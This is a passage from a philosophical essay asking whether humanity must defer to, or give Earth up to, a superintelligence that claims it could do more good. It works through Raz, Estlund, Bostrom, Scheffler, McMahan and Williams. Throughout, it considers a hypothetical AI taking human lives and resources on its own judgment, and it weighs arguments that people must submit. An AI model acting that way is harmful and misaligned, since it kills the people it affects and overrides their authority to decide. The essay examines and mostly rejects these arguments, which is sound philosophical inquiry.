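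Petersen's argument moves from recognising other people's goals to adopting them, and that step is doubtful. A woman may know exactly why her parents wanted her to be a dentist, and see herself as continuing their line, without wanting to be one. Petersen himself concedes that the argument might not apply to a machine with a simple enough goal, and he puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be "superethical" at about 30%. If he is right, people have some reason to expect that the machine would consider their wish to survive before asking them to die.

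In *What might superintelligences value?* (Oxford University Press), the philosopher Tim Mulgan agrees that the values of superintelligences might converge but doesn't find this reassuring. He contrasts Hume with the followers of Immanuel Kant, who he says hold that some things are worth wanting and that rational beings will eventually want the same things. Mulgan argues that a superintelligence can be reliably friendly only if it understands from the inside what it is like to have goals, pleasures and relationships, which would make it a rational agent. If the Kantians are right, it might then study the universe, discover a God or a cosmic purpose, and conclude that human beings are irrelevant to it. Trying to make machines friendly could therefore lead them to abandon humans for that God or purpose.

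Petersen thinks moral insight makes the machine safer, while Mulgan thinks it might turn the machine against us. Mulgan's scenario is harder for anyone who wants to refuse to defer, because the machine is neither lying nor confused. But people may not share the universe's purpose, just as a factory's neighbours may not share the factory's, so they could ask why they have a duty to serve that purpose even if the machine understood it perfectly.

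### From adviser to authority

People may have good reason to believe everything the machine tells them and still not owe it obedience. Joseph Raz's account of authority is unusually favourable to the machine. Under the "normal justification thesis" in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), one person normally has authority over another if the second would comply better with the reasons that already apply to her by following the first's directives than by working out for herself what those reasons require. A hiker on a glacier has good reason to avoid crevasses. If she will avoid more of them by doing what her guide says, his directives should replace her own guesses about the snow. Zagzebski modelled her account of belief on Raz's account of authority.

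Raz's thesis is about people's reasons, which can go beyond their interests. For example, a commander may be right to send soldiers into danger to defend their country. So although it may seem absurd that an authority could serve people by having them killed, their deaths don't by themselves rule out its authority.

However, the thesis covers all the reasons that apply to people, and the machine in the reference case has mentioned only how much good it could do. If people also have special reasons to protect their own children or keep promises to each other, a legitimate directive would have to reflect those too. Raz later added that people must be able to form a reliable belief that an authority meets the conditions. By that standard, a machine wouldn't yet have authority if it met the other conditions but had no way to show this.

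Raz also has an independence condition, which limits authority to matters where it is better to get the right answer than to decide for yourself. Even if a computer could choose a better spouse for you than you could, you might reasonably want to choose for yourself. The decision to give up your life, or to let your species end, seems at least as personal.

An advocate can reply that independence matters less when our mistakes harm other people. Nobody thinks a motorist should decide for himself which side of the road to drive on, and humans who keep Earth prevent an enormous amount of good. This reply has some force, but a motorist on the wrong side of the road threatens people who have a right not to be hit, and we don't yet know that anyone has a right to Earth's matter. The advocate would first need to establish that right, perhaps by appealing to welfare or moral status. Raz also gives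 no way to compare the value of independence with the value of a planet.

Raz discusses whether authority might lapse when a directive is *clearly* mistaken, which is different from being badly mistaken. If you add up thirty numbers, exactly one of which has a decimal fraction, and get a whole number, anyone can see the error even though it may be tiny, but people might miss an error of several thousand unless they redid the sum. If the machine is wrong to ask for humanity's death, its error is enormous, but a committed utilitarian wouldn't find it obvious. People who are certain that nobody could owe such a sacrifice would say that they can see the mistake without checking the machine's reasoning.

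### Why an expert isn't automatically a boss

David Estlund argues that expertise doesn't by itself give anyone authority. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he imagines replying to an expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Your neighbour may be a brilliant nutritionist, but she can't make it your duty to eat lentils by ordering you to. Stephen Darwall makes a similar point against Raz. You might save for retirement far better by treating a financial expert's advice as binding, but you wouldn't wrong the expert by ignoring it.

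Estlund mainly addresses the view that the wisest citizens should rule. He argues that a justification for political power must be acceptable to every qualified point of view, and that people can reasonably disagree about who is wise. He adds that any group chosen for its education might have biases that nobody has identified. The superintelligence would be one judge, with its own history, deciding in its own favour. We normally disqualify human judges from cases in which they have a personal stake, even when we think they are honest.

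Emergencies are the best counterexample. After a plane crash, a flight attendant who knows how to treat the injured tells an uninjured passenger to help. Most of us think he has to do as she says, although he never agreed to obey her. Estlund accepts this example and explains it by what he calls normative consent. It would be wrong for the passenger to reject her authority, so rejecting it doesn't release him from it.

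An advocate of deference could argue that humans would likewise be wrong to refuse the superintelligence, and they might be, but the flight attendant's authority comes from more than her knowledge. Injured people need help, the passenger can give it with little sacrifice, and somebody has to coordinate the work. If she told him to give up his organs, few people would think her training obliged him to. To use Estlund's explanation, the advocate must first show that it is wrong to withhold Earth, so the machine's superior judgement can't be what makes it wrong.

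Mark Murphy argues in *An Essay on Divine Authority* (2002) that even God's perfection would not be enough to give him authority. A God who knows everything, can do anything and is perfectly good might command only what people already have decisive reason to do, so that they should always do as he says. But his commands might only point out those reasons, as a map shows where a cliff is, without creating new ones. To have authority, God's commands must themselves create reasons. Murphy finds nothing in perfect knowledge, power or goodness that guarantees this, and a superintelligence would fall far short of perfection in all three.

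Believers have other arguments for obeying God. John Locke held that people are God's property because God made them, and some say we owe God obedience out of gratitude for existing. Neither argument would apply to a superintelligence, since people would have made it. Murphy himself thinks we have good reason to place ourselves under God's authority voluntarily. People could also choose to submit to a machine, but one person's submission wouldn't bind her neighbours, and a wise person might exclude orders to die from the agreement.

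The strongest reply to both Estlund and Murphy is that authority doesn't matter if the machine is always right. Someone who knows that a map is flawless has good reason to stay away from a cliff marked on it. Similarly, if an infallible machine says that you must give up your life, then you must, whether or not it has authority over you. This is correct, but the machine would only be reporting a duty that something else creates, such as the welfare or moral status of those who would benefit. If nothing creates that duty, an honest machine with perfect judgement will tell people that they may go on living.

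Authority would still matter in other ways. A machine that had it could turn an optional sacrifice into a duty by commanding it, as the ship's captain can with the deck. People who disobeyed would wrong the machine as well as anyone who lost out. If the machine had no authority, its command would add nothing to the case for giving up Earth.

### Bostrom's cosmic host

Humans might have reasons to defer to superior minds they have never met. Bostrom argues in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024) that there is probably a "cosmic host", meaning one or more powerful beings whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. These might be advanced alien civilisations in an enormous universe, gods, the programmers of a simulation we live in, or even superintelligences we build later. The host's members could have worked out norms for living together, much as countries have, perhaps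 by modelling each other's choices without ever meeting.

Bostrom gives several moral reasons to respect such norms and one prudential reason, which is that the host might treat us better if we did. It might control our future, and if we are living in a simulation, it might be able to continue our lives after we die. Only the last possibility would give people much of a selfish reason to accept death. But bribes and threats don't create duties. A mugger's victim has no duty to hand over her wallet, even though it is sensible to do so.

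One moral reason is that morality might partly consist in cosmic norms, or an idealised version of them. Whatever they required would then be right by definition. This is the most far-reaching and most speculative of Bostrom's suggestions. It would make torture for entertainment permissible if the host's norms permitted it, and most of us would instead conclude that morality doesn't consist in the host's norms. The idealised version avoids this problem only if something other than the host's preferences determines which norms are ideal.

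Another moral reason is that the host's members may know more about ethics than we do. Bostrom asks why our species, with its odd evolutionary path and troubled history, should be a more reliable judge than the typical member of the host. This is the argument from expertise again, with the added problem that, as Bostrom acknowledges, we may have no access to these experts' opinions except through our own moral thinking. He suggests that we could imagine how things look to an outsider and keep our options open until we know more, which we could not do if we were extinct.

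Bostrom also compares us to people who have reason to respect others' wishes. If everyone else in a sleeping compartment wants the window open, you may have a moral reason to leave it open even if you are strong enough to close it. A guest may have to follow house rules that seem misguided, and a new immigrant should perhaps obey mildly harmful laws. These examples are convincing because complying requires only a small sacrifice. If the other passengers asked you to jump off the train so that they could have your bunk, you would have no duty to do it. Guests and immigrants also arrived in a place that already belonged to someone else, and as far as we know, humans did not.

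Bostrom wants us to build a superintelligence that becomes a "good cosmic citizen", which cooperates with others and doesn't insist on its own way. As a limiting case, he says that a superintelligence fully aligned with the host would shut itself down if it came to think that the host would prefer it not to exist. He doesn't conclude that people should die for the host. The shutdown rule is for a machine that its designers could build without a desire to survive, whereas humans already have that desire and have people who depend on them.

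The superintelligence in the reference case would be a newcomer too. Bostrom suggests that a hard maximising attitude might be wrong, and that the host might let each citizen use some resources for its own purposes. One arrangement he considers gives more votes to civilisations that were there first. We have no idea which norms the host has adopted, if it exists, but they could forbid a new superintelligence from taking an inhabited planet.

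## Whether people may resist a sacrifice that would do more good

If converting Earth would produce far more impartial value, meaning value counted without giving extra weight to one's own interests, a utilitarian would conclude that people must let it happen. Most other moral theories say that people can sometimes refuse to make the world better when doing so would kill them. But philosophers usually test this permission on cases involving a few deaths or a few hundred, and the gain in the reference case could be astronomically larger.

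### Hobbes and Locke on being killed

Hobbes thought people could give up almost any right, but not the right to resist someone trying to kill them. In his view, people give up rights only to get something good for themselves, and dying gets them nothing, so a promise not to defend yourself against force is void. As evidence, he pointed out that armed men take criminals to their execution, even though the criminals consented to the law that condemns them.

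The right to resist permits people to defend themselves but doesn't oblige anyone else to let them. Hobbes held that a sovereign may rightfully execute a subject and that the subject may rightfully fight back. Humans could likewise rightfully resist a superintelligence, even if they had promised not to.

Hobbes also wrote that dominion over everyone belongs naturally to anyone whose power is irresistible. His example was God, but a superintelligence might come close to having such power. In *Leviathan*, Hobbes bases human equality partly on the fact that the weakest person can kill the strongest, by plotting in secret or joining others in the same danger. If no human plot could succeed against the machine, people would lose this basis for equality with it. They would still have the right to resist, because that right depends on what they lose by dying, not on their chances of winning.

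The weak point is Hobbes's psychology. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends gives up his life without expecting anything in return. A defender of Hobbes's conclusion could instead say that holding anyone to a promise to die is unreasonable. People could then volunteer for the sacrifice but change their minds at any time.

Locke holds that everyone has a duty to preserve himself and, when his own preservation "comes not in competition", to do as much as he can to preserve the rest of mankind. In the reference case, people's own survival does compete with helping others, so Locke's duty to help others would not require anyone to give up Earth. On his view, even volunteering would be wrong, because God made people and only God may decide when they die.

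Readers who don't share Locke's religious premise are left with his other one, which is less helpful to humans. He says people may not destroy each other because they have similar faculties, and so were not made for one another's use as the "inferior ranks of creatures" were made for ours. A superintelligence would not have faculties similar to ours, so if similar faculties were all that protected people from each other, people might have no protection from it.

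### How much sacrifice morality can demand

Many philosophers now defend a similar permission without appealing to God or self-interest, by objecting that consequentialism is too demanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* explains that on a standard consequentialist view you must die if that will save two strangers, and may not spend the evening watching television if you could do more good at a food bank. Kagan, in *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much*, describes ordinary morality as treating some sacrifices as supererogatory, meaning admirable but not required. He complains that most philosophers accept the objection to consequentialism uncritically.

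Consequentialists sometimes reply that their theory is less demanding in practice, because people know much more about their own needs than about strangers' needs. This reply doesn't apply to the reference case, where everyone knows that the machine would do more good. Others accept that morality is demanding and argue that we underestimate our duties. Peter Singer, for example, argues that you must save a child drowning in a pond even if you ruin your clothes. But that duty is much less demanding than a duty to sacrifice your life.

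Some attempts to make morality less demanding would help humans little. Liam Murphy argues that you only need to do as much good as you would have to do if everyone else did their share. This would greatly reduce what each person owes to charity, since the total would come from many donors. But in the reference case, everyone doing their share means everyone dying. Other philosophers suggest that people only have to do a reasonable proportion of the good they could, such as two-thirds. This might let humanity keep a third of Earth, but someone who could do good only by dying would still have to die, because the proposal limits how much good people must do without considering how much they lose by doing it.

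Scheffler (1982), in *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, takes that loss into account. He gives each person an "agent-centred prerogative", a permission to give their own interests up to M times the weight of other people's. You may refuse to do what is best overall unless others would lose more than M times as much from your refusal as you would lose by complying. Scheffler argues that people naturally care about their own lives and projects out of proportion to their importance from an impartial standpoint, and that morality should reflect this.

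Suppose M is one million and a woman has 50 years left to live. She may refuse to die until the gain to others exceeds

50 × 1,000,000 = 50 million life-years.

That sounds like ample protection, but the same multiplier applies to her smaller sacrifices. If a child with 70 years to live is in danger, and an hour spent on the rescue counts as an hour lost, she may leave the child to die once the rescue would take more than 37 minutes:

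| M | She may refuse to die unless others would gain more than | Most time she must give up to save the child |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1,500 life-years | 2 years and 4 months |
| 1,000 | 50,000 life-years | 26 days |
| 1 million | 50 million life-years | 37 minutes |
| 10³⁰ | 5 × 10³¹ life-years | Less than a trillionth of a second |

So a multiplier of one million is far too generous in ordinary life and far too small to protect humanity. If eight billion people have an average of forty years left, they could together refuse any gain up to 3.2 × 10¹⁷ life-years. If the Virgo Supercluster held 10³⁸ simulated people, Bostrom's figure, they would live that many life-years in about a ten-trillionth of a second. People could therefore no longer refuse if taking Earth let the machine begin expanding even slightly more than that much sooner. Any finite multiplier fails if the stakes are large enough.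 Setting M at 10³⁰ would let people refuse until the machine could begin about 3,200 years sooner, but it would also let someone allow a child to die to avoid the effort of blinking.

The multiplier doesn't have to be the same for every sacrifice. Tim Mulgan's *A Non-proportional Hybrid Moral Theory* (1997) rejects Scheffler's fixed proportion between the size of a sacrifice and the strength of the reason against making it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a permission that strengthens as the sacrifice grows. You might have to put up with a headache if others would gain five times as much, but have to give up your legs or your life only if they would gain twenty or thirty times as much. This deals with the drowning child case. But thirty times the loss is tiny beside the gains in the reference case, so humans would need a multiplier that becomes infinite when their lives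 are at stake.

Some philosophers think that a few sacrifices, such as being tortured to death, are so terrible that nobody ever has to make them. Scheffler leaves open whether any such sacrifices exist. If death is one of them, humans may refuse to die for a superintelligence, however much good it would do. But it is doubtful that death is always too much to require. Suppose a woman could stop a plague that will kill everyone else on Earth, but only by exposing herself to a fatal dose of radiation. Many people would say she has to do it.

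The permission to resist is more plausible if large enough harms can override it but benefits of any size cannot. The woman might then have to die to stop the plague, but she would not have to die to bring trillions of happy beings into existence. A utilitarian will object that happiness is equally good whether it comes from preventing a loss or from creating someone new. But someone with a person-affecting view has a reason to draw the distinction, since only the plague would harm people who exist.

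### Whether the machine may take what people may keep

Permission to refuse a sacrifice doesn't make it wrong for others to impose it. This is a particular problem for Scheffler's theory, which says that producing the best outcome is always permissible. Humans would be allowed to keep Earth as long as their prerogative to refuse applied, but the machine would also be allowed to kill them for it if that produced the best outcome.

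Kagan objects that if M is large enough to let you keep $10,000 instead of using it to save a stranger's life, it also seems to let you kill your rich uncle to inherit $10,000. Scheffler replies that a killer usually loses far more than someone who merely declines to help, through shame, prison and damage to his own character. He adds that a world in which people routinely killed for their own projects would be catastrophic, and he considers a ban on harming people when doing so makes the outcome worse. That ban might protect the uncle, but it wouldn't forbid the machine from killing humanity, because those killings would make the outcome better.

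To protect humans from the machine, a theory needs a constraint, a rule that forbids some acts even when they would do the most good. The obvious candidate is the rule against killing innocent people, provided that people remain inviolable when a higher being arrives. An absolute constraint would forbid the machine to take Earth whatever it might gain, but it could also condemn humanity to extinction. In *The Liability of Justified Attackers*, Steinhoff (2016) imagines a laboratory fly carrying a virus that could wipe out humanity. An innocent person is standing in front of the fly, and the only way to stop it from escaping is to kill him and then shoot it. An absolute constraint would forbid killing him, even though the fly would then escape.

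Threshold deontologists avoid this result by saying that constraints no longer apply once enough is at stake. On this view, a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five, but may do so to save a city. Critics ask why the threshold should be a thousand lives and not 999. This objection isn't decisive, since heaps exist even though no exact number of grains makes one.

The reference case raises the harder problem of what counts towards the threshold. Even if each killing had to save a million lives, the machine would need to save only eight quadrillion people, a tiny fraction of 10³⁸. So if creating happy lives counts as saving lives, no finite threshold will protect humans for long. But the usual argument for a threshold is that it would be monstrous to let a catastrophe happen just to avoid doing wrong oneself, and leaving Earth as it is would not be a catastrophe. A threshold deontologist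 can therefore choose to count only the harms that the killing would prevent, as Agar does when he accepts killing in supreme emergencies but not in supreme opportunities.

A limit on adding up small claims might also protect people. In an example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, a technician is trapped under equipment at a television station and is receiving painful electric shocks. Freeing him would interrupt a World Cup match that millions of people are watching. Most of us think someone should free him immediately, no matter how many viewers there are, because no viewer would lose anything comparable to his suffering. Similarly, if the machine wanted to use Earth to give each of 10³⁸ minds an extra second of pleasure, none of their claims could compete with a human's claim to stay alive.

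Refusing to add up claims protects humans only when the benefits to each individual are small. If each mind would otherwise die, its claim would be as strong as a human's. And if the machine itself would gain a billion good years from Earth, refusing to add up claims would count against humans, because no single human would have as much to lose as the machine, and it wouldn't matter that there are eight billion of them. A defender of humanity would then have to return to the constraint against killing, since the machine's claim, however large, is to what other people need to live.

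### Fighting back against a justified attacker

Philosophers have examined resistance to justified attackers, like the engineer who diverts the trolley, mostly through cases from war. In *Self-Defense Against Justified Threateners*, McMahan (2013) imagines a plane carrying five bombers on a raid that will save 100 innocent civilians. The explosion will also throw debris into a neutral country, killing all five inhabitants of a village. The villagers have an anti-aircraft gun, and McMahan asks whether they may shoot down the plane, assuming that the raid is justified.

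McMahan, in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, distinguishes *infringing* a right, which is breaking it with justification, from *violating* it, which is breaking it without justification. The bombers are justified, so they only infringe the villagers' right to life. McMahan reports that most people he has asked think the villagers may shoot anyway. He once defended that view but now thinks they may not, though he doesn't claim to have proved it.

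McMahan argues that neither of the most likely justifications for shooting works. The first is that the bombers have become liable to attack, so shooting them doesn't wrong them. But then neutral strangers could apparently shoot them too, and so could the enemy soldiers whose crimes made the raid necessary, which seems absurd. The second is that the villagers may put their own lives first. He thinks this would justify too much, because if you were fleeing a murderer across a narrow, wobbly bridge and a stranger was sitting in the way, it would let you shake her off to her death.

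Steinhoff answers that the bombers are liable to defensive attack. The villagers infringe nobody's rights by living in their village, and they have done nothing to forfeit their right to defend themselves. It would be strange for them to keep a right to life but lose the right to protect it. He denies that strangers may therefore join in, because someone's lack of a right against attack is not by itself a reason to attack him, and people with no connection to the villagers lack the reason that the villagers have.

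Steinhoff also changes the example so that 500 neighbours with anti-aircraft guns defend the villagers. He argues that, on McMahan's view, the neighbours would become liable themselves by attacking people who aren't liable. The bombers could then kill all 500 neighbours, as well as the five villagers, to save 100 people. This is a serious problem for McMahan. In the reference case, his view would mean that innocent people waiting to die would lose their protection as soon as they tried to prevent their deaths.

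As with the workman's switch, McMahan is more sympathetic to resistance that doesn't kill anyone. He thinks it would probably be permissible for the villagers to jam the plane's bomb doors by remote control, even though the 100 civilians would die. Preventing a rescue is less serious than killing. For example, you may kill a murderer in self-defence even if he is a surgeon who would have saved two patients tomorrow, but you may not throw a grenade that kills him and two bystanders. McMahan adds that if the raid would save enough people, the villagers would have to allow it, and if it would save even more, they might have to give up their own lives to help.

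Disabling an unconscious superintelligence would be like jamming the bomb doors, since nobody would die. The humans who did it would also have a better case than the villagers, because they would not be preventing a rescue. The world would lose a great deal of possible good if the machine did not get Earth, but McMahan's upper limit concerns people who will otherwise die, so it doesn't obviously apply.

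Killing a conscious superintelligence would be harder to justify. But McMahan's villagers would kill as many people as they saved and leave another 100 to die, while humanity would be killing one being to save eight billion. Unless the value of lives that don't yet exist counts, killing the machine would be the lesser evil. (Freitas's Entropic Defense rule would compare the order lost on each side instead.)

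The machine is also in a worse moral position than the bombers. Their raid would go just as well if the village were empty, but the machine would use the matter people live on and perhaps the matter in their bodies. Philosophers often think it is worse to use people for a goal than to harm them as a side effect. Jonathan Quong extends this to using what belongs to them. McMahan agrees when someone seizes medicine another person needs to survive, but disagrees about the use of a public bridge, which belongs to nobody in particular. Converting people's bodies, homes and crops seems much more like seizing the medicine, while converting an empty desert is closer to using the bridge.

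McMahan's example is the Winter War, which was fought over land. In 1939 the Soviet Union wanted Finnish territory to help defend Leningrad and offered a larger area in exchange. Finland refused, and the Soviet Union invaded. More than a million civilians later died in the German siege of the city. Yet almost everyone outside the Soviet Union admired the Finns for fighting, and McMahan says that many Finns still regard the war as nearly holy. He asks us to suppose that the Soviets had a good enough reason to take the land. It is hard to know how much we can infer about that case from the admiration, because few of the admirers thought the invasion was justified.

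Humans would have a weaker case for resisting if the machine were trying to save minds that already existed. Suppose it was running 100 trillion conscious minds that would all die without Earth's energy. It would save 12,500 of them for every human it killed. Under McMahan's view, people might then have to let it happen. Even Steinhoff accepts that high stakes can make self-defence wrong. If a dictator will kill 100 innocent people unless you let his son slap you, you should take the slap, though the son has no right to hit you. Death is incomparably worse than a slap, so the example doesn't show that you would have to die for the 100 trillion, only that it can be wrong to use your right to defend yourself.

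Someone whose own life was not at risk might not be permitted to stop the machine. McMahan thinks a neutral stranger may not jam the bomb doors, because she would be choosing five lives over 100 without being one of the five. He allows that parents may have a separate permission to defend their children, based on their relationship. This restriction would hardly matter on Earth, where everyone would be a victim. But if the lives of 100 trillion minds were at stake, an astronaut safe on Mars would need a special reason to intervene, such as having family on Earth or owing some loyalty to her species.

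### Whether anyone can agree for everyone

The machine would need no other justification if humanity consented. But humanity can't consent as a single body, so some people would have to agree on behalf of the rest.

In *Leviathan*, people create a state through a covenant "of every man with every man", in which each gives up the right to govern himself on condition that the others do too. Those who dissent from the majority's choice of sovereign must accept it. But no one gives up the right to resist being killed, so a majority that voted for extinction couldn't oblige the minority not to resist.

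Locke gives majorities wide powers, but not the power to kill everyone. The *Second Treatise of Government* says that people form societies for the mutual preservation of their lives, liberties and estates. Such a vote would defeat that purpose. Locke also argues that people can't give a government more power than they have themselves. Since he thinks they have no right to end their own lives, they can't give a government the right to end them.

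Someone who rejects Locke's ban on suicide could say that adults may consent to their own deaths, but they still couldn't consent to anyone else's. If 99.99% of people voted for the sacrifice, about 800,000 people would not have agreed to it. A fair vote might justify demolishing their houses, but it wouldn't justify killing them.

About a quarter of the world's population is under 15, and children can't give valid consent to dying. Parents make many decisions for them, including dangerous ones such as whether to have heart surgery. But a parent who agrees to surgery is supposed to do it for the child's benefit, and dying to make room for a superintelligence would not benefit the child.

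An advocate might appeal instead to Derek Parfit's Consent Principle, which McMahan mentions. Under this principle, it is wrong to treat people in ways they would not have sufficient reason to consent to. Sacrificing the villagers might pass this test, since someone could rationally agree to die so that many more people would live. Perhaps humans could also rationally agree to die for a magnificent future. But the principle describes only one way an act can be wrong, so an act that passes may still be impermissible. For example, a surgeon may not take a person's kidney without asking, even if that person could rationally agree to give it to a stranger.

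Future generations raise a different problem. Suppose everyone alive today promised the machine that it could have Earth in 150 years. They would all be dead by then, and the people living on Earth would not have made the promise. Thomas Jefferson argued in 1789 that one generation has no right to bind the next, even to repay its debts, and this promise would take everything the next generation had. If people stopped having children, as in Shiller's gradual replacement, there would be no later generations to bind, but today's children would still grow up without having agreed to the promise.

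## Partiality towards human beings

Someone might refuse to give up Earth because the people who would die are human, as she is. This reason is simpler than any theory of rights, but many philosophers distrust it. They call it speciesism, an unjustified preference for one's own species, and compare it to racism and sexism. The British philosopher Bernard Williams defended it as a perfectly good reason in *The Human Prejudice*, a lecture he gave late in life that ends with superior aliens deciding whether humanity should go on existing.

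### Mattering to ourselves

Williams first rejects the idea that human beings have a definite importance in the universe. Renaissance writers celebrated man as the most perfect creature, while Luther thought him wretchedly fallen, but both assumed that his condition was of absolute importance. Williams finds a similar assumption in people who feel that the size of the universe makes human life absurd. They think we have failed a test of cosmic significance, and Williams replies that there is no such test. The same reply works against de Garis's appeal to the size of the universe.

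Humans are still important to humans, and Williams thinks we need claim nothing more. If we hear that there are human beings in a burning building, we send help without asking anything else about them. Singer says that moral importance should depend on being a person, which roughly means being rational and aware of oneself over time. Williams asks why those qualities should matter morally if being human doesn't. If they matter because we value them, the same is true of being human. If they matter because a universe containing them is simply better, we are relying on the cosmic point of view again.

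So when the machine in the reference case says that Earth could support far more good, Williams would ask from whose point of view. An advocate of deference can answer without appealing to a cosmic point of view. People already care about suffering outside their own species, and Williams himself calls this a human disposition. If the machine would use Earth to relieve suffering, humans can see from their own point of view that this is good. This concern would then conflict with another human concern, partiality towards human beings, and Williams's argument so far gives no way to rank the two.

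Utilitarians often explain impartial value by imagining an ideal observer who takes in everyone's suffering and cares about all of it equally. Williams says that doing this for even a few seconds would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone who acted on it would annihilate the planet. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, quotes Singer and the bioethicist Julian Savulescu, who reply that the observer would take in all the happiness as well. Grau doubts that this would console a sane and decent observer, whom he compares to Dostoevsky's Alyosha Karamazov, who would refuse to create a happy world if it required torturing one child to death.

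Grau may be right about how a human would react, but that doesn't discredit the observer's standard. An accountant can add up a town's debts correctly without feeling every debtor's despair. Williams is more convincing when he says nobody could live while caring equally about all the suffering in the world. That is a reason not to demand such concern from people, but distant suffering is still just as bad for whoever feels it.

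### The aliens' verdict

Williams says that if aliens came to eat us, it would be crazy to debate their rights. He quotes the nineteenth-century egoist Max Stirner, who held that a tiger attacking him was in the right and that he was also in the right to strike it down.

Williams then imagines visitors who are benevolent, reasonable and much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have found that too much attachment to one's own species or culture causes instability, so they plan to painlessly rid us of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Some humans collaborate, while others resist under the banner "Defend humanity", rather as Basque separatists defend their identity. Williams says the resisters are appealing to an ethical idea we already have, loyalty to our species. We have never had to spell it out because no other creature on Earth could use the same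 idea on behalf of its own species.

In the last version, the aliens know our history well and conclude that this part of the universe will never be better until we are gone. The collaborators gave up their prejudices because principles they shared with the aliens required it. Those principles might now require them to accept extinction, and if they hesitate, they can't rule out that their reluctance is another self-serving prejudice. Williams thinks the only question left is "Which side are you on?"

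He doesn't claim that benevolent aliens would reach this verdict, or that believers in universal principles would have to agree with it. He is criticizing the hope of justifying every part of human life to a higher authority, which he thinks leads to self-deception or self-hatred. He also points out that principles we shared with the aliens might not tell us how to live together, and that the best arrangement might be to agree not to attack each other and to keep well apart. In the reference case, that would leave people with Earth.

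Singer's answer to Williams's question is "I'm on the side that does what is right". He thinks it far-fetched that a fair-minded judge could find our removal to be the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, but says that if it were, we should overcome our tribal instincts and accept it. But someone could give the same answer as Singer and still join the resistance. If killing innocent people is wrong even when it makes the world better, the aliens are doing wrong. This rule isn't a prejudice in our favour, because it would also forbid humans to exterminate the aliens for the sake of something better still. Williams leaves room for this kind of resistance but moves past it too quickly.

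Savulescu says that people could resist out of self-interest, even if morality required them to die. Grau objects that this changes the subject, since Williams was asking whether a believer in universal principles could justify resistance *morally*. Savulescu also concedes that we might have reason to save or create vastly superior lives instead of continuing the human line.

### The comparison with racism

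Racists have usually supported their prejudice with false claims about other people's intelligence or character. Williams says that "it's a human being" works as a reason without such support. Savulescu replies that this difference is an accident of history, since a racist could also say "he's white" without further support. Grau answers that Williams was describing how these attitudes actually work. That is a fair reading, and Williams admits that the difference doesn't prove our partiality towards humans isn't a prejudice. But Grau's reading doesn't give us an answer to a racist who offers only "he's white" as a reason.

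Self-interest could also explain the difference. *Bio-Conservatism, Partiality, and The Human Nature Objection to Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2016) points out that, as far as we know, only humans can understand the claim that humans come first. Since humans also benefit from it, nobody has had to defend it to an outsider. A superintelligence could be the first outsider to ask for a defence.

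A better defence would start from what racism does to its victims. Racists have enslaved, excluded and murdered people, and feeling attached to a group doesn't commit anyone to doing that. Williams notices that many critical people oppose group loyalty in dominant groups but accept it, up to a point, in subordinate ones. He doesn't try to explain this, but one explanation is that weak groups mostly use loyalty to keep what they have, while strong groups often use it to take what belongs to others. Humans would be the weak group compared with a superintelligence, so their loyalty would be more like the Basques' than a slaveholder's. Loyalty would be a much worse excuse if humans were mistreating digital minds that depended on them.

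Savulescu also objects that species membership is arbitrary, because it amounts to a chromosomal structure or an ability to interbreed. He argues that if we found out half the people on Earth were made of silicon, we probably wouldn't be very bothered, so biology can't be what we care about. Grau agrees that biology isn't what matters, but says the everyday idea of a human being does, and that this idea is much older than genetics and would cover the silicon people too. He notes that Patrone (2013), in *In Defense of the 'Human Prejudice'*, also denies that Williams had a purely biological idea in mind.

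Savulescu also changes the burning building example so that the people inside are permanently unconscious. We would then feel much less need to use every resource to save them, which suggests that our concern in Williams's example is mostly for persons. But personhood doesn't explain everything. Grau cites the philosopher Cora Diamond's observation in *Eating meat and eating people* (1978) that we don't eat our dead. A corpse can't reason or suffer, yet most of us would be appalled at the idea of eating one, even if the dead person had no relatives to upset. Diamond thinks that a common argument for animal rights misunderstands our relations with both people and animals, and she looks for a better way to defend animals.

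McMahan has suggested that a practice like not eating the dead may need revising, rather than the theory that can't explain it. Even if Diamond is right, her example shows only that being human matters in some way, not that eight billion human lives outweigh any amount of good.

Savulescu also attacks Williams's theory of reasons. Williams held that you have a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead you to it from your existing motivations. Savulescu says this means that parents who didn't care about their children would have no reason to care about them. Grau replies that Williams counted loyalties and emotional dispositions among our motivations, so a neglectful father might come to care if he thought about it properly. The dispute settles little about whether we have reason to favour human beings, because if some reasons apply to us whatever we care about, this could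 be one of them.

### Family, country and species

Hardly anyone thinks it is prejudiced to save your drowning brother before a drowning stranger. Pugh and his colleagues ask whether loyalty to humanity could be justified in the same way. Family loyalty rests on a close relationship that is valuable in itself, and nobody has such a relationship with eight billion people. So they consider loyalty between citizens instead, since most citizens are also strangers to one another.

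The philosopher Thomas Hurka says that national partiality depends on a shared history and the good it has produced, such as a national health service. A former SS soldier has a long history with his comrades but no right to favour them, because what they did together was evil. A man would also have no special reason to favour a clone of his wife, because he had not shared a life with the clone.

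Humanity passes this test to some extent. Only other humans shared the part of our history in which we developed the capacities that make us persons, and humans have together produced science, art and a great deal of welfare. They have also produced slavery and genocide, so the argument depends on the good outweighing the evil. The model fits humanity least well on closeness, because most humans never meet, and Hurka thinks groups whose members interact closely have stronger reasons for partiality than groups that produce comparable goods without much interaction.

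*Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement* (2016) concludes that partiality to humanity gives us only weak reasons, which rank below the respect we owe to persons of any species. On this view, someone who can save either a human or an equally admirable alien from a fire may choose the human, but must save the alien if the human is permanently unconscious.

They go further in the other paper, suggesting that we could save humanity instead of an objectively more valuable alien civilisation, "at least up to a point". These claims are hard to reconcile. If the civilisation is more valuable because of the persons in it, a reason that always ranks below the value of persons can't justify letting it perish. Partiality would sometimes have to outweigh other persons' interests, and they don't say by how much.

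McMahan thinks partiality towards our own species could justify doing only "marginally more" for it. If that meant 10% more, people could save eight billion humans instead of 8.8 billion aliens with equally good lives, but not instead of nine billion. The machine from the previous section that needed Earth's energy to keep 100 trillion minds alive would save 12,500 minds for each human it killed. Many people would save a brother before two strangers, but fewer would save him before 12,500, and most humans have weaker ties to each other than brothers do.

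### What partiality permits

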